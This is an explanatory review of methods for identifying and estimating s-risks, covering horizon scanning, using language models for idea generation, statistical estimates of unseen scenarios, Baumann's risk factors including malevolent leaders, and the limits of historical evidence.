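*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2018) offers a set of questions for working backward from a catastrophe. The questions are which critical system it affects, how the harm spreads around the world, and why prevention or mitigation fails. According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, the framework has seven kinds of system, three kinds of spread and four levels at which prevention can fail, which makes 84 combinations.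 Avin and his co-authors illustrated the framework with only eight scenarios, from asteroid impacts to a sudden halt in geoengineering, so there is plenty of room to look for gaps.

The first of their questions applies poorly to s-risks, because a global catastrophe usually involves the breakdown of something people depend on, whereas factory farms cause suffering when they work as intended. The question about failed prevention applies much better.

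One danger of working backwards is that a clever person can write a plausible history for almost any ending. One safeguard is to mark every step that depends on luck or an unexplained change of motive. Another is to have someone else work forwards from the present and see whether they reach a similar ending. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, people who study global risks tried a forward method, writing stories about the future of their own field and then evaluating them.

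### Horizon scanning

In a horizon scan, a group looks for early signs of change and decides which deserve attention. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the version that conservation scientists run every year. About 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each sends a facilitator anonymous summaries of two to five issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially important. The facilitator circulates all the summaries, and everyone scores each issue.

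The best-scoring issues go on a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each participant looks for evidence for and against around five issues that other people proposed. These are usually outside the participant's own field, because outsiders have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will contribute their knowledge at the workshop. There, the group discusses the shortlist without revealing who proposed each issue. Everyone then scores the issues again, alone, and the group publishes the top 15.

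The procedure grew out of the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds, ideally converging. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge mostly uses variations on a newer protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Its participants argue directly with each other and don't have to agree. This seems better suited to searching for strange scenarios, because pressure to converge would tend to eliminate an idea that only one person takes seriously.

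CSER researchers led a horizon scan of bioengineering, published as *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020). They recruited 38 participants from 13 countries on six continents, asked them for "novel, plausible and high-impact" issues, and received 83. Participants anonymously gave each issue a score out of 1,000 for likelihood, impact and novelty, and said whether they had heard of it before. This reduced the list to 41 issues, which the group discussed at a workshop and scored again.

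The final list had 20 issues, five most relevant within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six later. They included laboratories that run experiments for remote customers without asking why, genetic changes designed to spread through populations of farm pests, and the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain. Kemp and colleagues left the 20 unranked to avoid suggesting more precision than the scores could support. Their list differed substantially from that of a similar scan three years earlier, which had 27 participants from Britain and the United States. They think this was partly because their participants were more diverse, and also because the methods had improved, the definition of bioengineering was broader and the research itself had changed.

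A scan by Dal Prá and colleagues in 2024 covered global catastrophic risks as a whole. *What could go wrong?*, whose author took part, reports that 32 scientists submitted 96 issues that they thought were flying under the radar, and that the group cut these to the 15 that most of them considered important:

- Four concerned technology and conflict: AI in nuclear weapons systems, AI in a biological arms race, autonomous weapons, and AI-generated falsehoods that destroy trust in the truth.
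- Five concerned the environment: mass displacement by climate change, a weakening of the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon, extreme heat, political radicalisation in response to ecological damage, and rapid warming after an interruption to geoengineering.
- Three concerned fragile systems: cascading failures in food supply, the loss of major trade hubs, and colliding satellites.
- Three concerned government and public knowledge: weaker states, a declining ability to reach decisions based on accurate information, and advanced surveillance states.

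The surveillance states come closest to an s-risk, because such a regime might be impossible to remove. None of the 15 is about the suffering of animals or artificial minds. Specialists already knew about most of them. The worry about a chain reaction of satellite collisions, for example, dates from the 1970s. The scan found neglected dangers, which is useful but different from finding undescribed ones.

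This limitation probably applies to the method in general. Scanners look for signals, such as an early paper on a new technique, so they can only notice changes that have begun. A mechanism that depends on undiscovered physics produces no such signals. The method has had some success with changes already under way. According to Kemp and colleagues, the conservation scans identified microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before these subjects drew public attention. But the scans publish 15 issues a year, and a few successes are weak evidence of accuracy without a count of the issues that came to nothing. Evidence on the parent method, the Delphi technique, is also limited. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found only one study of its long-term accuracy.

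A scan aimed at s-risks would need participants from outside the field, because people who already study s-risks have read the same few papers. Slaughterhouse vets, historians of prisons, game designers and engineers who maintain very large computer systems know more about how suffering goes unnoticed or becomes routine.

### Asking language models

In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered making "AI for strategy research" its main empirical agenda for the year. The agenda aimed to get future AI assistants to contribute to research that does not rely on experiments, such as deciding which problems to work on. The center expected AI companies to put great effort into building excellent research engineers and much less into assistants for conceptual work. It also thought human-level assistants could help it make substantial progress on its own agendas. The other two candidates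 for the main agenda were how models acquire personalities and how they behave in long interactions with each other. The research the center later reported for 2025 was mostly on other subjects.

An assistant can help with strategy research in many ways, and proposing new scenarios may not be the most useful of them. Variety matters most in a search, because one rough scenario that nobody has described is more useful than many polished versions of familiar ones.

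Researchers who study idea generation usually measure variety as semantic distance, meaning how much the ideas in a set differ in meaning. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does this for sets of product ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes single ideas from models as comparable to human ideas in novelty and quality, but reports that separate sessions with a model produce less varied ideas than separate people do. Running a hundred sessions with one model is closer to asking the same well-read person a hundred times than to asking a hundred people who have lived different lives.

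Essays show the same pattern. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, even after the researchers changed the prompts and settings. Newer models might do better, but *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of work on the variety of model output, finds a lack of variety both within single models and between models that different developers trained independently.

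*IDEAFix* (2026) tested whether better prompting helps. Some prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but all the models' answers stayed within one shared range and leaned strongly towards digital and technological innovation. If s-risk scenarios show the same tilt, models will produce many about rogue software and few about dangers from law, religion or farming, and a scenario won't be more credible because three different models produce it.

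How people use the model affects how varied their ideas are. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found in experiments that participants whose model asked them questions produced more varied ideas than those whose model took the lead and answered in one go. The first group's ideas were also more varied after the conversation than before it. A model that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas when participants had to think of unusual uses for things, but not when they had to invent products.

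These tasks are very different from imagining the worst possible futures, so the results are only a guide. They suggest that it is better for people to write their own lists first and then use a model to generate questions about what they left out, such as who else could be a victim and what would change if the makers were dead. The model can then work on one cell or precondition at a time, which should keep it from returning to the same themes. It can also search the literature for earlier versions of an idea, where its broad knowledge is a clear advantage.

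Some researchers have brought generative models into expert panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "Real-Time AI Delphi", in which the models help the panel reach a consensus. This might save time and stop experts from dropping out. It would help less with a search for new scenarios, where the useful contribution may be one that the rest of the panel rejects.

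### Estimating what a search has missed

Two formulas can help researchers estimate how much remains to be found after a search. Alan Turing developed the first during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. The statistician Anne Chao developed the second, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed.

Suppose a group of experts mentions scenarios 40 times in total, covering 22 different scenarios. Twelve come up once, six come up twice, and four come up four times. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be new is the number of scenarios named once divided by the total number of mentions, which here is 12/40, or 30%. If many scenarios have come up only once, the experts can probably name more. The estimate falls as they repeat scenarios already named, which suggests they are running out of new ones.

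The experts named 22 scenarios, including 12 that were named once and 6 that were named twice. Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen scenarios by squaring the number named once and dividing by double the number named twice, which gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12. This is a lower bound, so the experts could probably name at least 34 scenarios between them.

The estimates can help a researcher decide when to stop asking the same experts. At 30%, it is worth asking them for more. If another 40 mentions brought the figure down to 5%, it would be better to find different experts or try a different method.

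The 30% is the chance that a person will name a new scenario, and neither number is the probability of an unknown catastrophe. People mention scenarios that come easily to mind or appeared in a recent paper, so how often experts name a scenario has no fixed relation to how likely it is. The scenarios nobody has named might all be absurd, or one might be worse than all 22 on the list.

The formulas also cannot detect a blind spot that everyone shares. If 20 experts have read the same three papers and name the same five scenarios, no scenario comes up only once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero.

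Small editorial decisions can also have large effects. If the facilitator decides that four of the 12 scenarios named once are really two pairs of duplicates, eight scenarios now appear once and eight appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate then falls from 30% to 20%, and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen scenarios falls from 12 to four. Horizon scanners face a related problem. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports a 2017 scan, warns that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a specific one, so organisers have to frame issues at a similar level of detail.

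Physicists have run into the same difficulty with better data. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compared two methods of allowing for errors that nobody has thought of. Both widen the uncertainty according to how far independent measurements of one quantity disagree. In his case studies, they raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude, and normally differed from each other by about a factor of ten. Hatfield points out that such methods are themselves models and can fail, for example if the measurements share an unknown error. Comparing two telescopes that observe the same radiation can reveal a faulty instrument, but not a mistake in the underlying physics. Similarly, comparing the estimates of two experts from the same institute won't reveal the mistakes they share.

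A second, very different group is therefore more informative than a larger first group. Suppose group A names 22 scenarios and group B, working separately, names 20, but only five of B's are on A's list. A has then found a quarter of B's scenarios. If A has also found a quarter of all the scenarios that such groups could name, there are about 88, of which the two groups have named 37. This calculation also assumes that the groups are independent. If they share influences, the true total is higher.

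### How searches go wrong

Availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, is a particular problem for people trying to list dangers. The World Economic Forum has surveyed leaders and experts about global risks since 2006. According to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), terrorism and an influenza pandemic dominated the first report, which came a few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during a scare about bird flu. In 2022, the five long-term threats that respondents ranked as most critical were all environmental. In 2025, with a large war under way in Europe, they ranked armed conflict between states as the top risk for that year.

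Beard and colleagues see the shift up to 2022, from external threats to risks that societies create for themselves, as progress. The world also changed, so some movement in the rankings is reasonable. But a list that follows the headlines this closely is a poor guide to the distant future. If most entries in a list of s-risks involve the technology everyone is currently discussing, that is a sign of the same problem. A researcher can test for this by removing every scenario that involves language models and seeing what is left.

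Vivid detail causes a different mistake. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but it often makes the story more convincing. The evolving mining machines had six preconditions. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6%. Adding that the makers died in a war over the machines could only lower that figure, yet many readers would find the longer version more believable. To check for this effect, a researcher can ask one group to estimate the probability of the bare scenario and another to estimate the probability of the detailed one. If the second group's estimates are higher, the detail is misleading people.

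The third problem is that a small group may share one set of assumptions. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), whose argument first circulated in 2021, criticises the study of existential risk for this. It argues that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since its beginnings. This approach combines the beliefs that technology should take people beyond their human limits, that the right action creates the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future often matter most. Few people hold all three. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of its money comes from very rich donors.

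Cremer and Kemp argue that these assumptions affect which dangers researchers see. To call something an existential risk, researchers need a story about how it would kill everyone or ruin humanity's potential. Such a story is easier to complete for a speculative danger, such as AI, than for climate change, where data limit what they can claim. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that searches for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall risk, and by which plausible routes. They also want researchers to state their assumptions openly, borrow methods from the study of disasters, and give a much wider range of people a say.

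S-risk researchers don't fit the description exactly, because many hold suffering-focused views and would not try to maximise total well-being. But they share the interest in the far future and artificial minds, many belong to the same movement, and there are only a few dozen of them, so if anything the criticism applies to them more strongly.

One reply is that concern about extreme risks doesn't depend on a single moral theory. Beard and colleagues note that philosophers have defended a duty to reduce such risks by appeal to utilitarianism, ideals, the character of the person acting and a social contract. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is bad under most theories, but deny that this agreement extends to the far future, where people want different things. The reply works better for s-risks than for lost potential, since vast suffering is bad under nearly every moral view.

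Another fair reply is that a search for undescribed dangers has to be speculative, since considering only risks with good data would exclude every unknown s-risk from the start. Cremer and Kemp's demand for evidence is more persuasive as a rule for deciding which scenarios should receive money and attention than for thinking of them. They anticipate a third objection, that scholars are only exploring ideas and don't make decisions, and reply that the field's ideas have already reached the United Nations and the British government.

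The evidence is mixed on whether a broader group would find different scenarios. The bioengineering scan produced a very different list after its organisers widened the membership, but they changed the method and the definition at the same time. Cremer and Kemp themselves took part in the 2024 scan of catastrophic risks, but its final list had nothing on the suffering of animals or artificial minds. A varied group may not help much if it is asked a narrow question.

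CSER also warns that groupthink can affect even a diverse, well-run exercise. It recommends secretly asking some participants to criticise any emerging consensus or make proposals that go against expected trends. For s-risks, an easy first test would be to give the nine empty cells to a dozen people who have read nothing on the subject, and count how many of their answers the specialists already had.

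## Identifying risk factors and testing whether they matter

Even a thorough search will miss some scenarios, and many of those it finds will be too speculative to plan for individually. Researchers therefore also look for risk factors common to many s-risks. Baumann compares this approach to medicine. A healthy 30-year-old doesn't know which disease will threaten them at 70, but they should still eat well and exercise, because a poor diet and inactivity raise the risk of heart disease, diabetes and several cancers. If s-risks also share causes, reducing those causes could make a society safer even from scenarios that nobody has described.

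People who plan for disasters already work this way. A weak government may slow the rescue after an earthquake and so raise the number of deaths, even though it didn't cause the earthquake. *The Emergence of Risks*, a report by the International Risk Governance Council, describes twelve "contributing factors" that help new risks emerge in many fields. Several of them are psychological, social or economic.

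Existential risk researchers use the same idea. Ord calls a situation an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could push governments to build or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the concept to the AI systems of that time. They argued that a race between states to develop AI could discourage safety precautions and make armed conflict more likely, even if nobody ever built AI with human-level abilities. They mapped possible causal paths but did not estimate how much risk each one adds.

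Some conditions, such as a great-power war, plausibly raise both existential risks and s-risks. Others affect the two differently. Settling other planets would make humanity harder to wipe out but increase the amount of suffering that could exist. Baumann points out that the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal for extinction risk, since a vaccine is far more useful if it comes before the engineered virus. He thinks s-risks depend instead on how people behave later, when they have every technology that is physically possible.

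### Baumann's factors

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann describes four factors: advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, weak security against people who want to do harm, and hostility between groups with very different values. A fifth factor is malevolent leaders, whom he and Althaus studied a year later.

Without advanced technology, nobody could cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Space settlement is especially important because it could multiply the number of sentient beings. New inventions might also make suffering easier to cause, or give someone a new reason to cause it. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few black ones, each a technology that makes mass destruction easy. Baumann adds that some balls might be technologies that make mass suffering easy instead. Technology can also remove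 suffering that nobody wanted, as better methods of stunning animals do in slaughterhouses, so Baumann doesn't conclude that it is bad.

He thinks people could probably prevent most s-risks if they tried hard enough, but sees three reasons they might not. First, they might notice the danger too late. Societies usually deal with problems as they arise, which fails if nobody can stop the suffering once it has begun. For example, an AI system might need a "surrogate goal" from the start, which is a harmless extra goal that gives anyone who wants to threaten the system a target other than the things people care about. Second, competition could lead developers to skip such precautions for fear of falling behind. Third, powerful people might understand the danger and not care, particularly if the victims were animals or artificial minds.

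Hostility between groups increases suffering risks in several ways. A dominant group may ignore everyone else's moral concerns, including concern about suffering. Groups that refuse to negotiate also miss easy compromises, such as a small change to an industrial process that would spare millions of animals. Their conflicts may escalate until one side carries out a terrible threat. A wider range of values in a society also makes it more likely that somebody wants to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or revenge. Different values are less dangerous where people tolerate each other, for instance because they aren't certain that their own morality is right.

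Weak security matters because some people will probably always want to do harm. The worst case is a collapse of the rule of law, but Baumann also worries about societies in which the police work well against humans and can't control powerful AI agents. For s-risks, he thinks strong defence may be a greater danger than strong offence, because if nobody can successfully attack a regime, nobody can deter it from torturing the beings it controls. Civilisations in different galaxies might be safe from each other's attacks just because they are so far apart. Military planners usually worry more about strong offensive weapons, because a country that can destroy its enemy in one blow may be tempted to do so.

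North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and a network of political prison camps, is a small present-day example of the problem. But strong defence would also protect decent societies from conquest by cruel ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether the worst rulers would try to expand or be content with the victims they already had, and Baumann offers no evidence on that. The question would no longer matter if a single power came to control everything, but he thinks it is fairly likely that many separate powers will persist for a very long time.

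### The study of malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, asked whether cruel or ruthless people in powerful positions make the long-term future worse, and whether anything affordable could reduce their influence. The paper is the most detailed study of a single s-risk factor. It focuses on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

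- Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive others for one's own benefit.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Everyone has these traits to some degree, and Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people with very high levels of at least some of them. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a review that pools many studies, confirms this for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and finds all three somewhat more common in men than in women. The traits also seem fairly stable over a person's life, and genes account for part of the variation. If the traits are stable, a leader's character before taking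 power should help predict how they will behave afterwards.

Hitler, Mao and Stalin were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities ever committed, and all three showed signs of extreme narcissism and cruelty. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this correlation could mislead, because historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Comparing leaders of the same country is more informative. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. The Soviet Union had also changed by the time they led it, so personality may explain only part of the difference.

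Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent leaders could affect the distant future by starting wars, taking reckless risks with AI, or being more willing to make threats and carry them out. In the worst case, a sadistic dictator would use advanced technology to become immortal and rule the world permanently. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader risk factors "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in the connections.

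#### What could be done about them

The main proposal is to develop tests for malevolence that people can't cheat. Psychologists mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. Asking former colleagues might help, although a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans that show whether someone enjoys watching others in pain would be harder to fool, but would require a lot of scientific progress. Employers and political parties could then screen candidates for very powerful jobs, much as governments already investigate people who need access to secrets.

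Even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people, because few people are dangerously malevolent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates for office are malevolent, and the test correctly classifies 90% of the malevolent candidates and 90% of the harmless ones. It would flag 27 malevolent candidates but also 97 of the 970 harmless ones, so only about one in five of the people it flagged would be malevolent. Being flagged might justify a closer investigation, but not a ban from office.

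Althaus and Baumann also discuss political measures, such as reducing instability and polarisation, and genetic ones. They don't advocate genetic enhancement, but they argue that if parents start choosing embryos for personality, selecting against the most extreme dark traits would be important. They warn that a government could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness, and they consider public campaigning for the idea premature.

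#### Criticisms and later work

Critics can accept that cruel leaders do harm and still doubt that their personalities are the main cause. Unstable countries without the rule of law favour people willing to betray and kill, and power itself may corrupt. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have probably had a much larger effect on history than the personalities of individual leaders. They reply that tens of millions of people already oppose those ideologies or work for political stability, while malevolence gets little attention. This neglect is a reason to expect easy opportunities to reduce risk, but it doesn't show that personality causes much of the harm.

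A commenter on *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, takes the structural view further. The commenter argues that colonialism lasted as long as it benefited the dominant group and ended when colonies stopped making economic sense, so individual kindness or cruelty made little difference. If large-scale harm usually follows incentives, keeping bad people out of office will prevent less of it than Althaus and Baumann hope.

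Malevolence is also hard to measure. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that current tests identify the people who do the most visible harm, who aren't necessarily the most harmful. Many measures of psychopathy treat impulsiveness as central, but impulsive people often end up in prison, and a patient psychopath may do more damage in the long run. False accusations are a danger too, since a government could label its opponents psychopaths.

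*What is malevolence?* collects data on how common these traits are. A meta-analysis of 16 samples from Western countries, with 11,497 adults, put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% when researchers used a stricter checklist that emphasises criminal behaviour. In a survey of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, almost 17% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. The survey doesn't show how many would do so if they had the power. People can agree with a dramatic sentence without meaning it, but they also have reasons to hide such wishes.

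The same essay looks for evidence that malevolent people tend to gain power. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. The gap is substantial, but politicians and students differ in age and many other ways. A long-term study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work, and psychopathy is more common among prisoners and homeless people. The data are consistent with dark traits helping some people gain power, but they don't show how large the advantage is.

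*What is malevolence?* says that there is not yet a test for malevolence that people can't cheat. Its suggestions rely less on future technology than those made in 2020, and include better background checks, prizes and legal funds for whistleblowers, investigative journalism, and less concentration of power. It also asks whether AI systems could acquire malevolent dispositions. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the area "sometimes recommended", saying that work on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future but that it offers fewer good opportunities than the organisation's top priorities.

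*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism, a closely related risk factor, as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It attributes most deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements. Most fanatics aren't psychopaths, and many believe they are doing good. But the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits, and the movements give them devoted followers.

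The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about eternal punishment. Respondents counted as supporting it only if they agreed that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If the sample was split equally among the countries, each figure comes from about 180 people and could easily be off by five percentage points. Even so, the results suggest that a wish for extreme suffering is not limited to people with unusual personalities.

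One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident mainstream worldviews can be dangerous too, citing Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, where between 500,000 and a million people died in massacres that Western powers encouraged. Anyone who looks only for obvious fanatics would miss such harm, just as tests for impulsive psychopaths miss those who are patient.

### When several factors occur together

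Baumann worries most about futures that combine several risk factors. He guesses that a world with all four of his original factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because good conditions in one area can make up for bad conditions in another. If few people care about suffering but the political system gives every group a fair say, those few may still secure easy measures against it. If values are bitterly opposed but the law forbids deliberate cruelty, the worst outcomes may not happen. Without advanced technology, even the cruellest society can do only limited harm.

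An invented example shows how much this could matter. Factor A is a government that nobody can remove, and factor B is a ruler who enjoys cruelty. The chance of an s-risk is 0.1% in futures with neither factor, 0.5% with A alone, 0.4% with B alone, and 4% with both. A occurs in 20% of futures and B in 10%. The table compares the case where the two factors are independent with the case where they tend to occur together.

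| Factors present | Chance of an s-risk | Share of futures if independent | Contribution to total risk | Share of futures if linked | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 72% | 0.072% | 76% | 0.076% |
| A only | 0.5% | 18% | 0.090% | 14% | 0.070% |
| B only | 0.4% | 8% | 0.032% | 4% | 0.016% |
| Both | 4% | 2% | 0.080% | 6% | 0.240% |
| Total | – | 100% | 0.274% | 100% | 0.402% |

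If the factors are independent, only 2% of futures have both, but those futures account for 29% of the total risk. Removing A everywhere would lower the risk from 0.274% to 0.13%, a cut of 53%, and removing B would cut it by 34%. Removing both would cut the risk by 64%, less than the 87% sum of the separate cuts, because either step alone already eliminates the futures that contain both.

In reality the factors probably wouldn't be independent. Governments without checks on power attract ruthless people, as Althaus and Baumann note. If both factors occur together in 6% of futures, while each remains as common as before, those futures account for 60% of the risk. Weakening the link between the factors enough to bring the overlap back down to 2% would reduce total risk by about a third, even if unremovable governments and cruel rulers stayed just as common.

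Some writers conclude from such interactions that keeping many factors at moderately safe levels is better than eliminating one of them, which Vinding calls a "bounding approach". The example alone doesn't support this. If the factors are independent, halving how often A and B each occur would cut the risk by 38%, less than removing A would. The worst futures need both factors, so eliminating either one would prevent them. The case for spreading effort depends on how hard the reductions are. Nobody can make bad government impossible, and the first reductions in each factor are probably much easier than the last.

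The results also depend heavily on the 4%, which in a real analysis would be a guess. If the two factors' separate effects simply added up, the risk in futures with both would be 0.8%, and those futures would account for only 8% of the total risk in the independent case. Baumann's reasons for expecting a stronger interaction are plausible, but they aren't enough to determine whether the right figure is closer to 0.8% or 4%.

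### Testing a proposed factor

Anyone can call a condition they dislike a risk factor, so researchers need to test each proposal, partly by checking whether the condition causes s-risks or only tends to accompany them. People with tobacco-stained fingers get more lung cancer, but scrubbing their fingers wouldn't help, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Political instability might similarly produce both malevolent leaders and mass killing. Researchers can compare cases that differ in little besides the proposed factor, as with Stalin and his successors, or check which came first. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Hitler had set out his fanatical views by 1925, years before he took power. Being in power therefore can't have created his beliefs, though a third condition could still explain both his rise and the killing.

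A factor can also have the opposite effect from what people expect. Concern for suffering should reduce incidental s-risks, but Baumann notes that it might increase agential ones. This is probably because threats to cause suffering work best against people who care about it. Better policing could stop a lone sadist, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent. Researchers therefore have to ask how a factor affects each type of s-risk and then judge its overall effect. That judgment may be impossible if the effects are large and opposed.

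Some conditions matter a great deal but are nearly impossible to change. Technological progress is one, because many countries and companies pursue it, and each would gain by continuing if the others stopped. Baumann suggests that researchers ask how likely each factor is to arise, how AI might alter it, what practical steps would make it less likely, and how many people are already taking those steps. Promoting democracy may reduce several factors at once, but Althaus and Baumann think many groups already work on it, so one more organisation might achieve little.

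Finally, a useful factor should matter in many scenarios, since that is the reason for studying factors. One way to check is to randomly split a list of scenarios in half, use one half to think of factors, and count how many scenarios in the other half would be less likely without them. This stops researchers from choosing factors that fit only the examples they started with, but it can't correct for gaps in the whole list. If the list contains only scenarios about rogue software and cruel dictators, factors that make those scenarios more likely will seem more widely relevant than they are.

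Changes that let beings survive and reproduce however bad they feel are a candidate risk factor that isn't on Baumann's list, and they show how the tests work together. For example, breeders have produced chickens that grow so fast that many have painful legs, yet the birds live long enough to be profitable. The causal mechanism is plausible, because producers have less reason to prevent suffering when it no longer costs them money. The factor is fairly broad, since it might apply to both engineered animals and software, though it has little to do with threats or sadism. Governments could change it by regulating breeding. Its direction is less clear, because scientists might use the same techniques to reduce suffering by creating animals that thrive without feeling much pain.

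### The lack of outcome data

The main objection to this approach is that, unlike medicine, this field has no outcome data. Starting in 1948, the Framingham Heart Study followed 5,209 residents of a Massachusetts town and recorded who developed heart disease. Researchers could then compare smokers with non-smokers, and people with high blood pressure with everyone else. No s-risk has ever happened, so researchers can't make the same kind of comparison between worlds with and without one.

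Medicine also shows how easily plausible factors can mislead. For centuries, doctors recommended bloodletting for many illnesses, based on a theory that seemed to explain all of them. The advice didn't depend on knowing the disease, and the treatment often made patients worse. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from good data. In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among older women who took hormones, but a large randomised trial in 2002 found no such protection. The advice on diet and exercise is trustworthy because researchers have followed many people for many years, and comparing a list of s-risk factors to medicine doesn't make the list equally trustworthy.

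Researchers can study smaller harms, such as wars, dictatorships and factory farming, and hope that the same factors operate on a larger scale. This is more reasonable for some factors than others. Indifference towards distant victims has contributed to many kinds of harm, and there is no obvious reason it would stop doing so in a larger civilisation. By contrast, Baumann's claim about strong defence concerns conflicts between galaxies, which have no close parallel in history.

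A proposed risk factor can guide further research even if the case for it is mostly theoretical, but spending a large budget on it or accepting serious side effects requires stronger evidence. Screening politicians' brains because of a speculative link to the distant future would be hard to justify today. Paying whistleblowers' legal costs is easier to defend, because it could prevent harm within a few years even if it turned out not to affect the distant future.

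### Positive proxies

Defenders of the approach answer the objection by choosing goals worth pursuing for several reasons. Vinding recommends working with "proxies for future suffering", which are conditions people can observe now that probably indicate how much suffering there will be later. These include negative proxies to reduce, such as sadism among powerful people, and positive proxies worth promoting on many moral views, such as effective checks on leaders, willingness to compromise, concern for suffering, and AI systems that avoid escalating conflicts.

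Positive proxies make progress easier to track, because a campaign can count how many legislatures have strengthened their oversight of the executive. They are also more motivating goals than preventing a distant disaster, where even success has no visible result. Positive proxies also attract allies, and a field with a few dozen researchers can achieve little without outside help. Most people will never make s-risks their priority, but many of them want less corruption and fewer wars.

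However, a measurable goal can replace the real one. A legislature might create an oversight committee with no powers, and campaigners would still count it as a success. Popular goals also tend to have many supporters already, so someone who prioritizes s-risks might do more good with a neglected project, such as research on surrogate goals, than by promoting good government.

The greater difficulty is that even a tiny increase in the chance of an s-risk could cancel a large benefit in the present. Suppose a project would spare a million people from serious suffering today but would also raise the chance of an s-risk with 10¹⁵ victims by one in a billion. The expected number of additional victims would be a million, which would cancel the benefit. Anyone who counts future victims equally and takes such small probabilities seriously therefore can't rely much on a proxy's present benefits to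 make up for being wrong about its long-term effects. They still need evidence that it reduces s-risks more often than it increases them.

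## Using history, expert surveys and forecasts as evidence

Researchers can't estimate the chance of an s-risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because none has ever occurred. But if something has failed to happen in n similar and independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n. By this rule, ten thousand years of civilisation without an s-risk would put the annual chance below 0.03%, or about 3% per century.

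The rule doesn't help here because the trials aren't similar. Nobody in 5000 BC or 1950 had the technology to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

People who forecast the distant future also get no feedback. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, someone who estimates the chance of an s-risk by 2400 will never learn how good the estimate was. Baumann mentions both difficulties and concludes that the usual evidence-based methods don't straightforwardly apply. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from smaller past harms, expert surveys, and the track records of long-range forecasters.

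### Factory farming and slavery

Factory farming is the precedent writers on s-risks use most. DiGiovanni suggests that its rise plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. By the figures he cites, people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. The human population only about doubled in that time, so the number killed per person rose from around three to around nine. These figures leave out fish, and not all the animals lived on factory farms.

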